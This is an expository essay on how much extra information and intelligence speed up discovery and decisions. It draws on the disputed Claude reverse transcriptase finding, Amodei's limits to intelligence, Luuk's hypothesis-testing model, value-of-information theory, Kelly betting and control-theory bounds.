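If better minds could learn more from existing information, old data should contain discoveries that people have missed, and biology is a good place to look for them. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, 2026) reports that databases of genetic sequences hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years. Biologists usually search them with software that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the raw sequence might notice one, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

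The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, asked Claude to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One copy noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to the gene for one of the enzymes, which is found in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern looked a little like CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for such an analysis.

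More of the evidence was already in other researchers' results. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how the team went back to a 2022 experiment in which researchers had infected bacteria with one of these viruses and recorded the RNA it produced. The data included many small RNA molecules from the repeating region, which the original researchers had not studied.

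Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented this in September as a discovery Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experiment. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

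Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims credit only for the pattern beside it. The article adds that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that it did. He now thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

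The copies of Claude started from more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, and singling out one of them takes only about 18 bits. A few words about where to look, in a prompt or in training data, could therefore have replaced most of the search. This makes it hard for anyone to prove how little information a mind needed, because they have to account for everything it had been told.

Whoever deserves the credit, existing data contained a finding that most biologists had missed. That supports the idea that better minds need less new information, but not that they need little information in total, since Claude's copies had an enormous database to search. If Mestre's account of his own work is right, a human group had already reached essentially the same result, so the machine was faster but didn't find something people couldn't.

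Neither group's analysis of the old data has established what the system does. Perfil reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeating region into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that it produces small RNA molecules. They still have to do more experiments to find out whether the enzyme copies RNA into DNA and whether it uses those molecules.

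## The case that experiments and missing knowledge set the pace

To find out what the enzyme does, Anthropic's scientists will have to grow more bacteria, and bacteria grow at the same rate however clever the person or machine studying them is. People who hold the third view think much of science and business involves similar waits, but they disagree widely about how long a powerful mind would have to wait.

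### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects more from intelligence than most people who worry about slow experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei lists five things that might similarly limit a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

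One limit is time, because cells, animals, machinery and conversations with people all run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits, are a fourth limit. The last is physical law, which sets a maximum speed for signals and a minimum energy for erasing a bit.

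Amodei expects an AI to find ways round most of these limits, though not round physical law. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from experiments on live animals. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. A few people make most of them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, because they lacked the idea rather than the data.

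He therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would require progress at about a hundred times today's rate, but a single year leaves less time for slow experiments that have to be done in sequence. Suppose a new kind of treatment needs four rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. With enough laboratories, a million copies of an AI could develop a thousand such treatments in two years, but they couldn't finish even one of them sooner.

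A better mind could also reduce the data it needs by inventing better drugs. Amodei says clinical trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so halving the effect requires about four times as many patients. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months, though Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

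In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stop improving at about the level of the best humans. Amodei does expect AI to keep getting smarter, but he thinks the other limits will make each further improvement matter less. He describes his figures as guesses, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### Errors that nobody can remove

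Irreducible error is the prediction error that remains for the best possible predictor, given the obtainable data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who knows the odds does best by calling heads on every toss. They will still be wrong 40% of the time, however intelligent they are.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks are like this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where fast calculation is a great advantage, but expect to find relatively few real-world tasks like it. They say that in forecasting and persuasion, irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events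 such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that people can easily mistake their own limits for limits set by the world. He is replying to Neil Lawrence, who argued that limits on prediction place a limit on intelligence. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are near them. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its scoring gave 0 for perfect foresight and 0.5 for always saying 50%. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07.

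Someone who says 75% every time, and is right 75% of the time, scores about 0.37. A score of 0.07 is equivalent to saying 96% every time and being right 96% of the time. The ordinary forecasters would therefore have been badly wrong to attribute most of their errors to the unpredictability of events. But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people, and the superforecasters left very little room for improvement on these questions, most of which asked about the next few months. Forecasts over many years may also leave little room for improvement, because even the best possible forecaster would do badly. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task is impossible.

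*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or will soon falsify. If an AI does beat the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have set the limit too low, but there may still be a higher one.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument about learning from experience. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed them onto harder roads, which supplied better data. But this took more than two decades because each mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new knowledge about people and organisations to require experiments on them, from drug trials to economic policies. They think societies probably won't allow AI developers to expand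 such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate when the company tested it on existing records, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show how hard such errors are to catch before a system is in use. The case also supports the opposite view, because a sufficiently careful reader of the tool's list of inputs could have found the mistake without testing the tool on patients.

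In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed takes the argument about experience further. He argues that even if AI systems automated all of AI research, they would not quickly become superintelligent at everything else while shut in a data centre. Models can train on programmers' actual work, because it is code, but negotiators and chief executives mostly leave behind descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games, which would explain why Claude could describe the way out of Mount Moon and still not find it. He thinks better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, won't help when there are no relevant examples.

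An AI might instead perfect its ability to learn, then pick up everything else after leaving the data centre. Reed answers that it could not tell which way of learning was best without trying it on a varied set of real problems. This is a reasonable worry, but he overstates the case when he assumes the AI would have no relevant data. A first-time president still brings a great deal from other jobs. How much an AI could carry over is an empirical question, and Reed's evidence is that present models seem to improve mostly at what they have practised. He thinks superintelligence will arrive, but through years of use in real workplaces.

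### Luuk's model of discovery

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to calculate the wait for facts that Amodei and Reed describe in words. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) introduces the idea with the example of Archimedes. However brilliant he was, he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, long records of the planets' motions and the experiments on light that prompted Einstein's first theory of relativity. A strong enough mind might have invented the notation and calculus for itself, so the argument depends on the missing observations.

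Luuk wants to measure intelligence as skill in choosing what to test, without also measuring knowledge. He gives two systems the same facts and computing budget, and asks each for a ranked list of hypotheses to test. The system whose hypotheses pass more often, on average over many tasks, is more intelligent, with extra credit for passing hypotheses near the top of the list.

His model turns this skill into a single number, b, between 0 and 1. A share r of the available hypotheses is productive, meaning that a test would confirm them and leave the agent better off. With probability b, the agent picks the best hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r:

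chance of a good pick = b + (1 − b)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with b = 0.9 picks a productive one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and an agent with b = 0.1 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The stronger agent needs about 1.1 tests per success and the weaker one about 5.3, so the stronger is about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Good picks, b = 0.9 | Good picks, b = 0.1 | Speed-up |
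|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 90% | 10% | 9 |

As good hypotheses become rarer, random picks stop succeeding and success depends only on skill. The speed-up then approaches its upper limit of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents face 100 real hypotheses, some of which they already know to be true, usually mixed with worthless ones. The agents can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and the value of each depends on which others they have accepted. Every test takes a fixed time, which is 100 times as long in the setting that represents physical science as in those that represent digital work. Luuk ran each setting 100 times at five levels of skill and measured how long the agents took to make all the gains available to them.

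| Setting | Time, b = 0.1 | Time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up | Time, perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no worthless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
| 70% known, three worthless for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 10% known, nine worthless for each real one, fast tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 10% known, nine worthless for each real one, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 | 902 |

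Adding worthless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because the weaker agent slows down. The stronger agent takes about 13 units of time instead of 12. Luuk concludes that a sudden leap in technology would require good hypotheses to be hard to find and tests to be quick, a combination that is rare in the physical world. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when good hypotheses are hard to find, and in physical science each test then also takes a long time.

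The perfect chooser shows what remains when no test is wasted. Agents in the simulation confirm about 9 to 12 hypotheses in each run. At 100 units of time per test, nine confirmations take 900, and the perfect chooser needs 902. It needs only 9.4 where tests are fast. (The hypotheses also interact more in the slow setting, so test time may not account for the whole difference.)

### What the model assumes

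The ceiling of 9 comes from Luuk's choice of b = 0.1 for the weaker agent. When he lowers b to 0.009 and 0.0009, the ceiling rises to 100 and 1,000. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, so we can't use the formula to work out how far a superintelligence could outpace them.

In the simulation, the speed-ups over these weaker agents reach only 55 and 82, but the simulation could not have shown a much larger gap. With nine worthless hypotheses for each real one, only 990 are left to test at the start, and an agent that tested every one would take about 100 times as long as the agent with b = 0.9. Real searches can be far bigger. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and a chemist who picked among those at random would never finish.

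The minimum time matters more than the ceiling because it doesn't depend on b. It does depend on how the tests work. In the model, each test gives a yes-or-no answer about one hypothesis, takes a fixed time and must finish before the next starts. Luuk calls the fixed time "the model's strongest structural commitment". An agent might invent a faster test, but he points out that somebody would first have to check it against known results, which also takes time. He accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. He thinks more informative tests would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor.

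A familiar problem from medicine shows that they can do much better than that. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples carries an infection. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, and skill in choosing doesn't help, because all the samples look alike. But testers can instead number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and make ten pools of blood. The first pool contains a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative as 0, the ten results in order give the infected sample's number. A million samples would need only twenty pools, so the saving grows with the number of samples.

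The method works only if the experimenter knows that exactly one sample is infected and if the test still works on diluted blood. The laboratory can test all ten pools at once, so if each test takes a week, the answer also takes a week. No arrangement of pools can give it sooner. The pace of discovery therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments have to follow one another and how long each round takes.

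### How many experiments a better mind needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a better mind would need few rounds of experiments and could make many of them short. They argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait, and compare this to a shopping trip, where travelling faster doesn't shorten the hour spent in the shop. In the same way, faster thinking didn't shorten the doctor's wait for the blood culture.

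But they think the analogy makes the limit look stricter than it is, because a mind can also shorten the hour in the shop. It may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or find a faster test that is just as reliable. It can run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments into one and use extra thinking to untangle the results. It can build equipment that speeds up later experiments. If it still can't decide between its ten best guesses, it may be able to build a device that works whichever of them is right. They say engineers did this with the GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

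People already change their methods in this way when experiments become expensive. Software engineers release something that half works and fix what breaks, while the builders of space probes check everything in advance, pack in as many experiments as they can and add general-purpose instruments to test ideas they haven't had yet. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA, finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as an example of clever people removing a bottleneck. It also fits Luuk's reply, since researchers spent the earlier years developing and checking many of those methods. We can't tell from the project how much of that time a better mind would have saved.

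Their other main example is Einstein's general relativity. They say that its first test on new data, the eclipse of 1919, took eight years to happen, but that the delay held up no real progress because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein finished the theory only in 1915, so the eight years seem to run from an earlier version, which predicted half as much bending of starlight. This makes the example stronger, because Einstein corrected the prediction without any eclipse measurements. But astronomers had already spent decades recording Mercury's position, and few fields have such a precise, unexplained measurement. In biology, Amodei complains, data are plentiful but rarely isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

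AI research also needs experiments, so it offers another way to think about how far extra thought can replace them. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even purely software research needs computing power for experiments, and training runs can take months. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the same total computing power as today's companies but far fewer researchers and much less time. The post argues that if you expect this company to make much less progress than today's companies, you should expect one with a vast number of very fast automated researchers to make much more.

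That doesn't follow. Grounding half the pilots can cripple an air force even if doubling their number would achieve nothing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard formula from economics that describes such cases. With thought T and experiments E given equal weight, and both starting at 1, it is:

progress = (½Tᵖ + ½Eᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p measures how easily thought and experiments can replace each other. When p is negative, progress needs both, and a fixed number of experiments limits progress no matter how much thought is added. At p = −1, cutting thought to a tenth reduces progress by more than 80%, but increasing it tenfold doesn't quite double progress, and even unlimited thought would only double it. At p = −0.5, unlimited thought would multiply progress by 4, and at p = −0.1, by 1,024. People who agree that experiments set a limit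 could therefore still disagree about whether a superintelligence would be twice as productive as we are or a thousand times as productive. The limit probably differs between fields, and Yudkowsky and Soares's examples come mostly from physics and engineering, where extra thought has often replaced experiments.

Ageing is a much harder case. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of it, so that researchers can tell whether a drug works without waiting decades to see how long people live. A clever enough mind might quickly find a marker that predicts when people die, using stored blood samples from people who have since died. But it could not tell from those samples whether a new drug that improves the marker also makes people live longer, because none of those people took the drug.

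## How much a decision can gain from perfect information

A trial of the ageing drug would be valuable because its result could change what doctors prescribe. If they meant to prescribe the drug whatever the trial found, the result would not help their patients. Economists and statisticians use this idea to calculate the value of information, including complete information.

### A farmer and a forecast

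A farmer has to choose between two crops before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Crop A pays 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Crop B pays 4 either way.

Without a forecast, A pays 5 on average and B pays 4, so the farmer plants A and earns 5. With a perfect forecast, the farmer plants A before wet years and B before dry ones. That earns 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average, so the forecast is worth 2. The general formula is:

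value of perfect information = E[max u] − max E[u]

Here u is the payoff, E means the average over everything that might be true, and max means choosing the best action available. The decision-maker learns the facts before choosing in E[max u], but chooses before learning them in max E[u].

The forecast is worth at most 2 to anyone who starts with even odds and these two crops, however intelligent they are. A genius with the forecast would plant the same crops as the farmer and earn the same 7. A mind that could already predict the weather fairly well from other signs would gain less than 2, because it would have less left to learn.

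Most real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and their value doesn't rise in step with the number of bits they carry.

| How often the forecast is right | Bits per forecast | Average income | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The 60% forecast is worthless to the farmer, though a tip of the same quality let a gambler's money grow by 2% a toss. When the forecast predicts a dry year, there is a 40% chance of rain, so crop A still pays 4 on average. That is no worse than B, so the farmer has no reason to switch. The gambler was indifferent between heads and tails before the tip, so even a weak tip changed the bet.

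Perfect information is also worth most when the choice is close. If nine years in ten are wet, a perfect forecast is worth only 0.4, because the farmer would plant A anyway and rarely be wrong. The value peaks at 2.4 when 40% of years are wet, because the two crops then pay the same on average.

A cleverer farmer could also gain by finding a better crop. Suppose crop C pays 7 in both wet and dry years. A farmer who plants C earns 7 without any forecast, as much as a farmer who has a perfect forecast but knows only about A and B. Bostrom made a similar point when the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked him how a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology without years of trial and error. As Lee reports in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Bostrom replied that a smarter designer who didn't know some physical quantity precisely could "pick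 another structure that is more robust to uncertainty". Whether such a structure exists depends on the problem, just as there may be no crop like C for the farmer to find.

### When more information can hurt

The farmer can always ignore a forecast, so a free one can't lower the farm's average income. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem in the early 1950s. If you can produce a second report by blurring the first or adding noise to it, without observing the world again, then the first is at least as useful as the second to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and options. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, the second is equivalent to a blurred or noisy copy of the first.

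For many pairs of reports, you can't produce either one from the other. A report on spring rain and one on autumn frost might carry the same number of bits, and which is better depends on what you grow. But complete information is at least as good as any other report, because you could produce every other report from it.

The theorem assumes that reading the report takes no time or other resources, but reading at 10 bits per second takes time. It also assumes that the reader knows how far to trust the report and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it. In a market, other people usually do change their behaviour.

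*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an imaginary community that lives on corn. Each person has 100 units this year. Next year, each will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims, which are promises to deliver corn next year only if the harvest turns out a particular way. A claim on one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

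Suppose one woman secretly learns that the harvest will be good. She knows her claim to 80 units of corn in a bad year is now worthless, so she sells it for 40 units and uses them to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. She will then have 333 units instead of 200. If she had learned that the harvest would be bad, she could have ended up with 200 units instead of 80.

Hirshleifer measures well-being by the natural logarithm of the corn a person eats, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has plenty. The secret raises her average from 9.54 to 10.21, which is as good as nearly doubling her corn next year. Converted to bits, the gain is 0.97, the same as the entropy of a 60/40 event. The two are equal because the prices let her multiply next year's corn by 1/0.6 if the harvest is good or by 1/0.4 if it is bad, just as a gambler could by backing a certain winner at fair odds.

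But if everyone hears the news before trading, nobody will give anything for claims on a bad year, so everyone keeps what they had and their average stays at 9.54. Hirshleifer's answer to how much the whole community should pay for the news is "None at all!" The woman's gain came entirely from the people who traded with her.

Public information can even make everyone worse off. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 units of corn in a wet year and 50 in a dry one, while a neighbour will harvest 50 in a wet year and 200 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree to share equally, each will have 125 units whatever the weather. But if someone announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who expects 200 has no reason to share. With an announcement coming, each farmer therefore faces even odds of 200 or 50, which on Hirshleifer's measure is only as good as a certain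 100. The announcement is as bad for each of them as losing a fifth of the 125 units, so both would give up some corn to prevent it. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because a farmer who ignores the news can't make the other ignore it too.

News is more useful when people can still change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to grow 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad one, but not both. At the original prices, the bad-year corn is worth 1.25 and the good-year corn only 0.75, so everyone prepares for a bad year. If they all hear that the harvest will be good, they all switch, and the community has more to eat. If only one person hears it, she does best to keep preparing for a bad year, because she can sell her claims to bad-year corn to people who don't know that the year will be good.

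People who expect vast gains from access to information may be counting two kinds of gain as one. A machine that learned next year's prices before anyone else could become extremely rich, but much of that wealth would come from other people, and the advantage would disappear once they had the same information. A machine that learned how to make a better alloy could add something that nobody had before. Hirshleifer calls the first kind of information foreknowledge, which everyone will gain in time anyway, and the second discovery, which happens only if somebody looks. He notes that discoverers can also profit at other people's expense. Eli Whitney, for example, could have speculated on land and cotton prices before telling anyone that he had invented the cotton gin.

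### What a bit is worth to a gambler

Kelly extended his result to odds that don't match the true chances. As long as the bookmaker takes no cut, a tip raises the gambler's best growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. A stock market is more complicated than a horse race because many shares can rise at once and few lose all their value in a day. In *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, Barron and Cover proved that mutual information is an upper limit on the increase in growth rate there, so each bit can at most double the wealth an investor could have achieved without it.

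Most bits fall far short of that limit. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% tomorrow, learning which it will do gives you one bit, but an investor who can only buy the share or hold cash gains at most 1% from it.

Barron and Cover derive their bound from a result about mistaken beliefs. If one investor knows the true probabilities and another acts on wrong ones, the first investor's money can grow faster by at most the relative entropy, a measure in bits of how far the wrong probabilities are from the true ones. If everyone thinks a coin is fair, and you work out from old records that it lands heads 60% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.03 bits and your money can grow by about 2% a toss. You would gain exactly the same from a tip that was right 60% of the time about a fair coin, so in this case a better analysis of old data is worth as much as new information.

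These figures assume the best possible betting, and a gambler can easily do much worse with the same tips. With the 60% tip, staking everything on each toss gives the highest average winnings, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. A gambler who does this has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses, and Kelly notes that anyone who continues indefinitely is certain to go broke. Even staking two fifths of the pot each time, instead of the optimal one fifth, eliminates long-run growth. Traders who see the next day's news in advance also have to decide how much to bet on it.

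### What a bit is worth to a controller

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd calculate how much information can help a controller bring a system into a particular condition, as a doctor does when bringing down a fever or an engineer does when steadying a power grid. The controller can be anything that acts on the system. They measure the system's disorder by its entropy, the uncertainty about which state it is in.

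Some actions remove disorder without any information. A hand brake stops a car whatever speed it was going. Touchette and Lloyd's bound concerns what a controller can achieve beyond such blind actions:

disorder removed ≤ the most a blind action could remove + I(X;C)

I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the controller. Each bit the controller observes lets it remove at most one further bit of disorder.

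Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, you want it off, and your only control is a button that reverses its state. If you press the button without looking, you still have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp is off. If you look first, you gain 1 bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up off. A sensor that is right 75% of the time gives you only 0.19 bits. If you rely on it, the lamp ends up off 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the reduction equals the information you gained. But if you also have a switch that cuts the power, you can turn the lamp off without looking, and the information doesn't help.

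The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats each observation separately. Once the controller has made an observation and chosen an action, it is in the same position as a blind controller facing a narrower range of starting states. It can remove no more disorder from that range than the best blind action could. The observation narrows the range by I(X;C) bits on average, so the bound is I(X;C) plus the most disorder a blind action can remove.

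The "most a blind action could remove" is the maximum over all ranges of starting states, so it can be more than a blind action could remove in a particular case. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gives the example of a machine with 32 states. If the controller correctly names the machine's current state, the machine goes to rest. If it names the wrong state, the machine jumps at random to one of the other 31 states.

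Suppose the controller has narrowed the current state down to two possibilities. With one more bit, it knows which is right and can bring the machine to rest with no uncertainty left. Without that bit, it has to guess, which leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty. The single bit therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, because the informed controller removes only the 1 bit of uncertainty that was there at the start. The other 2.5 bits or so are uncertainty that a wrong guess would have created. In a system where wrong actions create a lot of uncertainty, a bit of information can prevent much more uncertainty than it can remove.

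Some systems also keep producing disorder. If small errors double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least 1 new bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation whose value jumps chaotically between 0 and 1. From step 50, a controller held the value near 0.74 by making small adjustments based on its current value. When they switched off the controller at step 150, the instability returned at once. A more intelligent controller might choose better adjustments, but it would still need to keep observing the system.

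### A short key to a large channel

Researchers who study goal-directed systems have also asked how much one observed bit can increase a controller's power to choose between outcomes, and the increase has no fixed limit. A mind that observes little may therefore still be able to do a lot, despite the bound of one bit for one bit.

To measure this power, suppose someone gives the controller a random goal, and an onlooker sees the result but not the goal. The more the onlooker can learn about the goal from the result, the more control the controller has. A controller that can reliably produce any one of 1,024 results has 10 bits of control, and one that gets the same result whatever it does has none.

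Suppose a communication channel can send a million bits to a screen, but the screen shows only zeros unless the sender also enters the right 50-bit password. There are about a quadrillion possible passwords, so a sender who has to guess has about a billionth of a bit of control on average. Learning the 50-bit password raises that to a million bits, and the gain would be even greater for a larger channel with the same password.

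Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds, because it limits how much entropy, or disorder, a controller can remove, and here there is almost none to remove. A sender who enters a wrong password gets a screen full of zeros, which is perfectly orderly. The right password lets the sender choose the result from an enormous number of possibilities, without making it more orderly. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy.

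The password is also useful only if someone has already built the channel and the sender knows how it works and has a message worth sending. Similarly, the few bits in a bank password or the combination of a safe are extremely valuable because other people have already put money in the account or safe. These examples support the view that access to information can make a decision-maker vastly more powerful, but they don't support collecting as much information as possible, because a billion bits about something else couldn't replace the 50 bits of the password.

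Thinking can't replace them either, if someone chose the password at random. A computer could try every possibility in about 36 years at a million guesses a second, but it would need about 36 million years at one guess a second. If the system locks after three wrong guesses, even a superintelligence would almost certainly have to get the password from someone or find a way around it.

### A lottery and a chessboard

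In a lottery, too, only information can improve a ticket's chance of winning. If players pick six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million combinations, and 24 bits are enough to specify the winning one. Anyone who had those bits before buying a ticket could win, even a child. Without them, a superintelligence would have the same chance as any other player if the draw is fair. It could only choose unpopular numbers, so that it would share the prize with fewer people if it won.

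In chess, both players see every piece. Even so, in late 2023 the chess program Stockfish was rated 3545, according to Understanding AI, while the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2839. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 706 points lower can expect to score less than 2% of the available game points. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but Stockfish is clearly the stronger player.

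Carlsen knows every fact about the board, but he can't work out everything that follows from them. The formula for the value of perfect information leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the decision-maker can find the best action without any effort. The farmer only has to compare two crops, but a chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, which makes about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves and nearly 3 quadrillion of ten. As a student in 2001, Lee helped write a program that examined every four-move sequence, and it beat his professor.

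Lee thinks chess has misled people about superintelligence. Its rules are simple and everyone can see the board, so more computing power always helps. He says most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge, which people often have to get by trial and error. A student who has reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, because they mostly repeat what she already knows. So in 2023 he suspected that AI would start to level off near human performance on many tasks once it reached the limits of human knowledge.

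The textbooks are a good argument against simply adding more data, but they don't show that AI performance will level off near the human level. Stockfish plays far better than Carlsen, though both see the same board. Running out of knowledge would stop AI near the human level only if people already got nearly everything they could out of that knowledge, and Lee doesn't show that they do.

Chess shows that complete information is not enough for superhuman decisions, since the best human player has it and still loses to computers. Superhuman decisions don't always require it, since in 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals without seeing their cards. Seeing the cards would have helped Libratus, but the professionals couldn't see its cards either, and it made better use of what both sides knew.

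It is harder to tell what is missing in cases like Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, one of Lee's examples. Edison tried 1,600 materials. Picking one material out of 1,600 takes fewer than 11 bits, so someone who knew the answer could have saved him all that work by naming it. Someone with a better theory of how materials behave when hot might have saved him most of the work without knowing the answer.

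## What happened when people and machines were given more information

Researchers have measured how much better people and machines did on problems when given extra facts. Nobody can rerun Edison's search to see whether a hint or a better theory would have helped him more.

### Eight horse-race experts

In a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of information overload that his institute was still running. The subjects were eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' records. Each looked through a list of 88 facts from the racing charts and picked the 5 he would most want to know, then the top 10, 20 and 40. The handicappers then ranked the likely leaders in 40 past races, using each of these amounts of information in turn.

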